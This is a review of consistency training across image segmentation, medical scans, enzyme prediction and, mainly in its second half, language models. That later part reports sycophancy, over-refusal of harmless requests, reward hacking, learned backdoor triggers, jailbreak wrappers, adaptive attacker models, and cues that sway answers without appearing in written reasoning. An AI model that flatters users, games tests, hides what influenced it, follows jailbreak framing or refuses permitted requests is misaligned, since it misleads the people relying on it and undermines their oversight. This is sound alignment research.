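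A Jensen–Shannon consistency penalty discourages differences between the class probabilities predicted at each pixel of the original and the restyled scene. A second penalty keeps the features of objects such as buses and bicycles close to those that the ImageNet-pretrained network computed before it was trained on images from the game, so that the model retains what it learned from real images.

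With ResNet-50 and no penalty, the invented styles raised the average score from 27.4 to 35.7. Adding the Jensen–Shannon penalty raised it to 39.7, and adding both penalties raised it to 42.4. The Jensen–Shannon penalty added 4.0 points by itself but only 2.1 when the other penalty was already in place. These contributions are larger than those Yue and colleagues found, though part of the total comes from the network's pretraining on real photographs.

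Chattopadhyay and colleagues matched this result without a penalty. They noticed that game images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, perhaps because a rendered road has little texture. Their augmentation keeps the phases of an image's Fourier transform and multiplies each amplitude by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation

σ = (αr)^k + β

where r is the frequency on a scale from 0 to 1. With their settings of α = 3, k = 2 and β = 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.25 for the broadest waves, 2.5 halfway up the scale and 9.25 for the finest.

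On the same kind of network, this averaged 43.8, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over three runs, compared with 42.4 for Zhao and colleagues' method. With ResNet-101, the two methods scored 45.4 and 45.3. The augmentation also raised a car detector's score on Cityscapes from 43.3 to 55.2. The best of four adaptation methods trained on unlabelled real images scored 53.2, and training with real labels scored 70.4.

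Varied styles can also account for much of the improvement in transfer. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, redrew game scenes in the styles of 10,000 paintings, where earlier studies had used about 8 to 15 styles. With ResNet-50, their method averaged 39.5 without a consistency penalty. An earlier method, which used 15 styles and a consistency loss across three versions of each scene, averaged 35.2. With ResNet-101, the gap was smaller, at 41.4 against 40.8. The methods differ in more than the penalty, so the comparison shows only that using many styles can outweigh adding a consistency penalty to a few.

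| Method | Network | Ordinary training | Altered images only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs as styles | VGG-16 | 27.0 | 32.1 | 33.3 |
| Invented styles | ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 35.7 | 42.4 |
| Amplitude noise | ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 43.8 | not tested |
| 10,000 paintings | ResNet-50 | 24.8 | 39.5 | not tested |

An augmentation can help without looking like real streets. Eisenhardt and colleagues also tried taking styles from the real test datasets, which domain generalisation would not allow, and paintings still gave better results. Street photographs resemble one another, so they probably offer less variety. The kind of variation also matters. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues reversed their scheme and disturbed the broad waves most, the average fell to 8.9, far below the result of ordinary training.

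All these methods imitate only part of the shift. The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that domain randomisation changes the style of a scene but not its content. A recoloured game street still has the game's buildings, vehicles and road layout.

### Street scenes with pretrained backbones

The benefit of simulated shift shrinks as the underlying network improves. On Cityscapes, the amplitude noise of Chattopadhyay and colleagues raised the score of a ResNet-101 by 12.4 points from 33.0, that of a transformer by 7.0 points from 45.6, and that of a stronger transformer system by 4.2 points from 53.0. The last two figures come from single runs.

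By 2026 the best systems started from much larger pretrained networks. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) combines CLIP with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. It keeps both networks frozen and trains only the parts that merge and decode their features. After training on the game, the system averages 68.6 on the three real datasets, about twice the score of pyramid consistency with ResNet-50. *GIFT* (2026) lists another pretrained system that scores slightly higher on Cityscapes alone (71.8 against 71.3). *LASA* (2026), which uses a vision-language model for guidance, averages 52.5.

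Most of the improvement seems to come from the pretraining. In a related test, Bai and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K and Mapillary. CLIP and DINOv2 averaged 70.9 without the team's two new modules and 73.0 with them, while the best ResNet-based method in the comparison averaged 56.4. As with ImageNet-R, the test domain may also be less new to networks with such broad pretraining.

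Bai and colleagues train without a penalty on pairs of original and altered scenes, so good synthetic-to-real segmentation no longer depends on one, but their experiments don't show whether adding one would help. The system trained on the game scores 62.5 on BDD100K and 72.0 on Mapillary, still below the 67.6 and 78.5 of the one trained on real streets in Cityscapes. Even the system trained on Cityscapes does much worse at night, where it scores 57.9, than in fog, where it scores 83.7.

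### Eye photographs and prostate scans from other hospitals

Medical scans differ between hospitals because hospitals use different scanners, imaging protocols and fields of view, and see different patients. Researchers often test models only on data similar to the training data. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* cites a review of 516 studies of AI for diagnosis from medical images, and fewer than 6% of those studies included external validation.

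In *HCDG*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained on all but one data source in each experiment and tested on the one held out. One task was to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup, a hollow inside the disc, in photographs from four sources that differed in camera or hospital. The other task was to outline the prostate on magnetic resonance images from six hospitals.

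Yang and colleagues simulate a new scanner by blending Fourier amplitudes between images from different sources, so the simulated styles come from real differences between hospitals. Earlier methods blend every frequency in the same proportion, but theirs varies the proportion with a bell-shaped mask whose peak is placed at random. The mask applies to the amplitude spectrum, where position represents frequency, so it selects which frequencies change most. It does not concentrate the change on the centre of the image, where the organ usually is, as they say it does. For each image, the program makes one blend per source and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

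The first form of consistency compares outputs. A model and its mean teacher both process two copies of each input, one mildly altered and one blended. A KL penalty pulls the model's output on each copy towards the teacher's output on the other.

The second form compares two tasks on the same image. Additional decoders predict how far each pixel lies from the organ's boundary, with positive values inside and negative values outside. The program turns a predicted distance d, on a scale from −1 to 1, into a probability that the pixel belongs to the organ:

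H(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20d))

A pixel on the boundary gets a probability of 0.5, one at a distance of 0.1 inside gets 0.88, and one equally far outside gets 0.12. A KL penalty then compares these probabilities with the ordinary segmentation. This check does not use simulated hospital data, so it does not depend on how realistic the blended images are.

Results are Dice scores, calculated as twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. The bus in the earlier example would score 2 × 60/(80 + 100), or 67%. The table gives the results for the prostate, averaged over three runs.

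| Held-out hospital | Scans | Ordinary training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radboud, Nijmegen | 30 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
| Boston Medical Center | 30 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Dijon | 19 | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| University College London | 13 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 12 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| Haukeland, Bergen | 12 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

The method improved the score at every hospital by 4 to 7 points, although the number of scans is small. The average rose from 83.8 to 88.9. The best competing method, which was not based on consistency, reached 87.7.

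On the eye photographs, the average rose from 86.4 to 89.6. The cup, which has a fainter edge, improved more than the disc (by 4.6 points against 2.0). Here the researchers also removed parts of the method:

| Training | Mean Dice score, eye photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4 |
| Uniform blending, output consistency | 87.9 |
| Bell-shaped blending, output consistency | 88.4 |
| Bell-shaped blending, cross-task consistency | 89.0 |
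| Bell-shaped blending, both | 89.6 |

Removing the output penalty and the teacher while keeping the blended images lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Removing the cross-task part lowered the score by 1.2 points, but that part also trains the network on the true boundaries, so the extra supervision may explain some of its benefit. The table has no row for blended images without either form of consistency, so it is unknown how much the augmentation contributes on its own.

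Yang and colleagues trained on data from several hospitals at once. A developer with data from only one hospital has no second scanner to take amplitudes from. The closest evidence for that case comes from Doerrich and colleagues, whose colour matching helped with a change of stain but not with a new source of retinal photographs. However, they studied classification with augmentation alone, not segmentation with a penalty.

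### A contrast change is not another hospital

Some medical studies that report robustness to distribution shift simulate the shift in testing as well as in training. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) uses chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, and creates its shifted test images by digitally changing the contrast of the ordinary ones. Several of the compared methods were trained on the same contrast changes, so for them the test measures resistance to a familiar distortion.

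The results still allow a comparison between plain augmentation and a consistency penalty when the simulation matches the shift exactly. On high-contrast mammograms, plain augmentation gave the best Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and true outcomes). AugMix did worse, although it trained on two high-contrast copies of each image with a consistency penalty. On X-rays, both methods handled the change better than the others. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' finding on rotated digits, where a penalty added nothing once the training copies covered every test angle.

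None of these medical experiments repeats its comparison with a stronger pretrained model. Yang and colleagues expect a better segmentation network would raise their scores, but did not test one. Gao and colleagues did use CLIP on the tumour slides, where stain jitter without a penalty added only about one point.

### Predicting how fast an enzyme works

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Two measured constants describe how well an enzyme acts on a particular molecule, called its substrate. The turnover number, k_cat, is how many substrate molecules one enzyme can convert per second. The Michaelis constant, K_m, is the substrate concentration at which the reaction runs at half its top speed. Measuring these constants takes time and money, so chemists would like to predict them from the enzyme's amino acid sequence and the substrate's structure. The predictions are less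 reliable for enzymes unlike those in the training data.

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudodata-guided Invariant Representation Learning Boosts the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, added a consistency penalty to four existing predictors. For every enzyme and substrate, they make an altered pair, which they call pseudo-data:

1. The program hides 10% of the enzyme's amino acids behind a mask symbol.
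2. If the predictor reads the substrate as text, the program rewrites the text with the atoms in another order. For example, CCO and OCC both describe ethanol.
3. If the predictor reads the substrate as a graph of atoms and bonds, the program masks 10% of the graph but spares rings, reactive centres and other functional groups.

The training loss is the squared error on the measured constant plus a weighted squared difference between the features of the original and altered enzyme-substrate pairs. Rewriting the substrate's text does not change the label, but masking amino acids may, because a single amino acid can be essential to the reaction.

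The test sets differ in the maximum sequence identity allowed between their enzymes and those in training, from 99% down to 40%. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average. Each cell shows the result without the penalty, then with it.

| Predictor | k_cat, 99% identity | k_cat, 40% identity | K_m, 40% identity |
|---|---|---|---|
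| DLKCat | 0.117 → 0.210 | 0.102 → 0.132 | 0.353 → 0.392 |
| UniKP | 0.372 → 0.408 | 0.260 → 0.312 | 0.449 → 0.462 |
| CatPred | 0.404 → 0.406 | 0.365 → 0.368 | 0.475 → 0.478 |
| OmniESI | 0.409 → 0.475 | 0.342 → 0.410 | 0.472 → 0.519 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. The largest relative gain Wu and colleagues report is 145%, for DLKCat at 80% identity. Its score rose from 0.108 to 0.265, which is still weak. CatPred's score hardly changed on the most unfamiliar enzymes. The researchers also appear to have chosen 10% masking because it gave the best results on these same enzymes, which would somewhat inflate the gains.

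The gain did not shrink as the predictors got better. OmniESI, the strongest on most of the tests, gained more than CatPred or UniKP in every column. This is more encouraging than the results for street scenes, although the comparison is between four different predictors rather than versions of one predictor with different pretrained parts.

The simulated shift resembles the real one only loosely. An enzyme with 40% identity to its nearest training example has different amino acids at most positions, whereas the program hides only a tenth of the amino acids. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the altered data. The researchers say the altered pairs enter training only through the penalty, and they did not try plain augmentation training with the same pairs.

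Chemists often want to compare close variants of one enzyme, and the penalty could make those comparisons less accurate. If a model learns to give the same features whichever amino acids are hidden, it may overlook the single substitution that makes a variant faster. Wu and colleagues used OmniESI with the penalty to predict whether each of 17 variants of two enzymes was more or less efficient than the natural form. It was right on seven of nine variants of the first enzyme and six of eight of the second. They give no results for OmniESI without the penalty on these variants, so it is unclear whether the penalty helped or hurt.

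## Consistency training of language models across changes to the prompt

A language model's answer can depend on parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the question. If a user adds "I think the answer is A" to a multiple-choice question, many models choose A more often, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy and treat it as a failure of consistency. Consistency training pairs a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with an altered copy called a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue that should not affect the answer. It trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one.

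The same method applies to jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with other text, such as a role-play, to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Developers don't have to write the right response in either case, because the model often gives it already when the cue is absent. The cues used in training simulate a shift, but real users will phrase their opinions and requests in ways the developers did not foresee.

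### Training on the response to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the simplest version of this training, which compares outputs:

1. The developers take a clean prompt and add a cue, such as the user's preferred answer, to make the wrapped prompt.
2. The model, as it is before training, responds to the clean prompt. This response, including any written reasoning, becomes the target.
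3. The developers fine-tune the model to produce the target when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the usual one for language models,

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the target. If the target had only two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss would be 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91.

Consistency training uses the model's own output for the prompt without the cue as the target, whereas plain augmentation training would use the correct answer. Consistency training therefore needs no labels, but it also trains the model to repeat its mistakes.

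### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare the model's internal computations instead. After each layer, a language model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's residual stream activations. Before training, the researchers tested whether making these activations equal on the clean and wrapped prompts would reduce sycophancy. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on a clean prompt and copied them over the activations on the wrapped prompt, at every layer and position.

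The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time with this patching and 49% of the time without it. Patching a single intermediate layer gave only 65%. Irpan and colleagues attributed the remaining 14% to ordinary mistakes or to the cue still influencing the model while it wrote its response.

Patching needs a clean version of each prompt, which nobody has when a real user writes to the model. Activation consistency training therefore changes the weights so that the model produces similar activations by itself. It minimises

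L = average over l and t of ‖h_{l,t}(wrapped; θ) − h_{l,t}(clean; θ₀)‖²

where h_{l,t} is the activation at layer l and token t, θ is the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training.

The average covers only the shared suffix, which is the run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the user's opinion comes before the question, the suffix includes the whole question. If the opinion comes at the very end, the suffix may be no more than an end marker, so the penalty applies to very few tokens. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching all positions, but training became unstable.

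### New questions with the same cue

Chua and colleagues tested output-level training on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which reasoned in writing before answering. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often the model gives the suggested wrong answer with the cue than without it. If it gives that answer to 30% of the questions with the cue and 10% without, the rate is 20 percentage points. Training with a suggested answer as the only cue reduced the rate by 86% on question sets held out of training.

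The written reasoning improved too. Chua and colleagues identified by hand the responses that argued coherently for the biased answer, which are the most likely to mislead a reader. The share of these responses fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. Accuracy on prompts without any cue fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it also fell to 61.1% in a control model trained on its own responses to clean prompts, so training for consistency does not seem to have caused the drop.

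Irpan and colleagues used the same kind of training data, built from science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA) and reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). They tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, then its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Before training | Old targets | Activation-level | Output-level |
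|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Both kinds of consistency training made the Gemma models avoid the suggested answer 10 to 15 points more often, usually with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the study, was less sycophantic to begin with and improved much less. Its gain from activation-level training was within the margin of error, and its accuracy dropped by 2.5 points.

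The column of old targets gives results for training on responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for the earlier study. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, probably because it was imitating a much weaker model. Irpan and colleagues call this capability staleness. They also describe specification staleness, where the stored responses follow guidelines that the developers have since changed. Fresh targets avoid both problems because the model being trained generates them.

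The effect of stale targets seems to depend on how old they are. In the jailbreak experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on MMLU when trained on responses from its immediate predecessor and 85.4% when trained on fresh targets, a difference within the margin of error.

### New cues of the same kind

A developer cannot list every way a prompt might sway a model, so transfer to new cues matters more in practice than improvement on the trained cue. Chua and colleagues tested their model on eight cues absent from its training, including one in which worked examples in the prompt contained a wrong answer. The biased reasoning rate fell by 37% on average, less than half the reduction for the trained cue. The rate still fell by about a third with only 2,000 consistency examples among 100,000 training examples.

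The transfer did not extend to reworded questions. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the model's answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 bits if the answer never changes and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two options. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as in the control model. Some cues also have no clean version. For example, the order of the answer options can influence a model, but the options have to come in some order.

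For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests used other collections of requests and a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar wrappers, so they do not isolate transfer to unfamiliar wrappers. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two test sets of harmful requests and two of harmless requests that look harmful.

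| Training | Harmful answered, ClearHarm | Harmful answered, WildguardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Output-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Output-level training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one set. Activation-level training caused fewer wrong refusals but stopped far fewer attacks. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Irpan and colleagues left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally include in training, and they expect that adding them would reduce wrong refusals.

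### Correcting the model's own responses

Output-level training uses a fixed set of target responses, and a model may memorise their wording instead of learning to ignore the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train on what the model currently writes instead:

1. The model responds to the wrapped prompt.
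2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the clean prompt and computes how probable it finds each token of that response.
3. Training makes tokens less likely if the current model finds them much more probable than the frozen copy does.

For each token, the difference is

δ_t = log p_current(y_t | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_frozen(y_t | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

If the current model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 after a user suggests A, and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, then δ_t = log 8, or about 2.1. If the two probabilities are equal, δ_t is zero. The average of δ_t over the model's own responses is a KL divergence, so it is a consistency penalty on probabilities, with the frozen copy as the fixed target.

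Han and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 new questions, with the user's opinion expressed in 60 wordings. The models adopted the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after ordinary output-level training and 8.1% with the new method.

Both methods stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed set of new jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, which is a harder test because the attacks adapt to the defence. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of new harmful requests against undefended models and on almost none against models trained with the new method. For ordinary output-level training, the paper gives three conflicting success rates for the attacker, 5% in the results section, 13% in the abstract and 87% in the introduction. The 5% average is consistent with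 the results section's figures for two of the individual models, 12% and 4%.

The older method also damaged the models more. After jailbreak training with it, one model, gpt-oss-20b, scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. However, in these experiments, Han and colleagues ran the older method at ten times the learning rate of the new one, which could account for part of the damage. The new method is slower because the model writes new responses throughout training. Its sycophancy runs took about 48 hours, compared with 2.5 for the older method.

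### From one kind of failure to another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds two internal penalties and four kinds of failure. In each layer of a language model, an attention step determines which earlier tokens to draw information from, and a small network called an MLP then processes the result at each position. The first penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights on the clean and wrapped prompts. The second is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the MLP's activations on the two prompts, which compares their direction but not their size. For activations of (1, 0) and (1, 1), this penalty is 0.29.

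In a held-out test of sycophancy averaged over five models, the attention penalty reduced the biased reasoning rate to 2% of its original value and the MLP penalty to 19%. Both did better than output-level training. The ranking reversed on the added failures:

- **Harmful personas:** The model adopts the identity of a harmful figure after reading biographical facts about that person.
- **Pre-written openings:** The model complies with a harmful request after someone else has written the start of its response.
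- **Repeated rejection:** The model's responses come to resemble distress after a user rejects them many times.
- **Learned triggers:** A phrase from earlier fine-tuning brings back harmful behaviour that the model otherwise doesn't show.

Output-level training nearly eliminated all four in the main tests. Gautam and colleagues trained the model on facts about one historical figure, and it then resisted adopting the personas of 43 others, which is strong transfer to new cues of the same kind. But no method worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it.

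The internal penalties gave almost no training signal for pre-written openings. This is probably because the two versions are identical up to the opening, so their activations already match there. With repeated rejection, the internal penalties made the responses worse.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training against one failure affected others. They trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure at a time and measured four failures. Lower is better in every column. Sycophancy is the biased reasoning rate relative to the untrained model, distress is a score averaged over the conversation, and the last column is the rise in compliance caused by a pre-written opening.

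| Trained against | Sycophancy | Harmful requests answered | Distress | Pre-written openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy, MLP penalty | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks, output-level | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Repeated rejection, output-level | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although it included no sycophancy prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that in both failures a misleading context pushes the model towards the wrong response, and that the model learns to resist such contexts in general. But the training did not reduce jailbreaks on this model (51% against 49%), which makes the explanation doubtful.

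Transfer can also do harm. After training against repeated rejection, the model answered 87% of harmful requests, up from 49%. It had presumably learned to respond calmly and keep helping, even when a request was dangerous. All these figures come from one model, so the pattern may differ in others.

Output-level and internal training also seem to work differently. Irpan and colleagues found that output-level training on Gemma 3 4B pushed the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as it made the outputs more alike. Gautam and colleagues found that the three internal methods change the activations in similar directions, while output-level training changes them in a different one. Neither type of training is best for every failure, and simply combining them has not yet helped in either study.

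### Context that should change the answer

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose making consistency a general training objective. They argue that ordinary training scores each response separately and so misses faults that appear only when responses are compared, such as sycophancy, where each answer may look reasonable by itself. They add a weighted consistency score, φ, to the usual objective. For each group of related prompts, φ is 0 if the responses satisfy the required relation and −1 if they do not.

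The required relation can be something other than equality. For example, a model that accepts a statement should reject one that contradicts it. Pres and colleagues also include agreement between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, so a model that reports being right on 70% of mathematics questions should be right on about 70% of them. They argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is usually easier than writing the correct response. Someone still has to decide which relation should hold for each group of prompts, just as developers of image models decide which features are nuisances.

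That decision is difficult when the prompt includes a user's opinion. A user who says "I think it's B" may be guessing or may be a specialist correcting the model. Irpan et al. and Han et al. test sycophancy using only wrong suggestions, so a model that always avoided the user's answer would score perfectly on the main measure.

There is some evidence that models learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues tested tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model's general score for following instructions did not fall (8.41 out of 10, against 8.35 before), but half of its training data consisted of ordinary instructions. Without them, the score was 8.25.

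Output-level training may also teach the model not to mention the cue, because it trains the model on responses to the clean prompt, which does not contain it. A model still influenced by the cue could then give a biased answer without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Pres and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy a consistency objective without being useful, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend training for helpfulness at the same time. They do not resolve when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

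Han and colleagues also use consistency training to teach a model to supply context missing from the prompt. They give a frozen copy of the model a relevant safety fact, such as that small children should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the model being trained receives only a parent's request for a recipe. The trained model learns to mention the danger without being given the fact. On safety topics absent from training, this worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third.

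### When the clean response is already wrong

All these methods assume that the model behaves well without the cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they removed every jailbreak example where the model had answered the clean request.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models that already had a fault. They deliberately trained the faults into seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on about 20 problems in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always right in these examples, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers too.

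The other faults were reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), broad misbehaviour after training on risky financial advice, and judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention the ambiance. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared and the share of 20 runs in which the fault appeared less often.

| Fault | Activation-level | Output-level |
|---|---|---|
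| Reward hacking | −55.2 points (100%) | −48.5 points (95%) |
| Broad misbehaviour | −17.2 points (95%) | −17.5 points (95%) |
| Reliance on "ambiance" | +9.5 points (30%) | −13.2 points (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points (10%) | +10.0 points (35%) |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy on average, though the increase under output-level training was not statistically significant. The other five methods, which fine-tune a model on its own responses after it has selected, scored or revised them, increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

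Africa and Mani propose that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. A model's attempts at reward hacking vary because there are many ways to game a test, whereas sycophancy is more stable because agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. They compared a small and a large model's responses to the same prompts, and the responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This supports their proposal only indirectly, because it compares two models rather than one model's responses to clean and wrapped prompts.

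The result depends strongly on whether the starting model has had instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning, but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

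Africa and Mani reconcile their findings with those of Irpan and colleagues in a similar way, by arguing that training spread the behaviour already present in the models' clean responses. Those responses were usually not sycophantic in Irpan and colleagues' starting models, but they often contained the fault in the faulty models.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the example Africa and Mani give, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no answer for the model to agree with. According to their appendix, their output-level method also compares predictions over the shared end of the two prompts, whereas Chua and colleagues train on a complete response. The experiment may therefore be weaker evidence about the original method than the shared name suggests.

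Africa and Mani advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training and to test for faults again afterwards. The later tests should cover more than sycophancy. On a separate test of harmful requests, average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.
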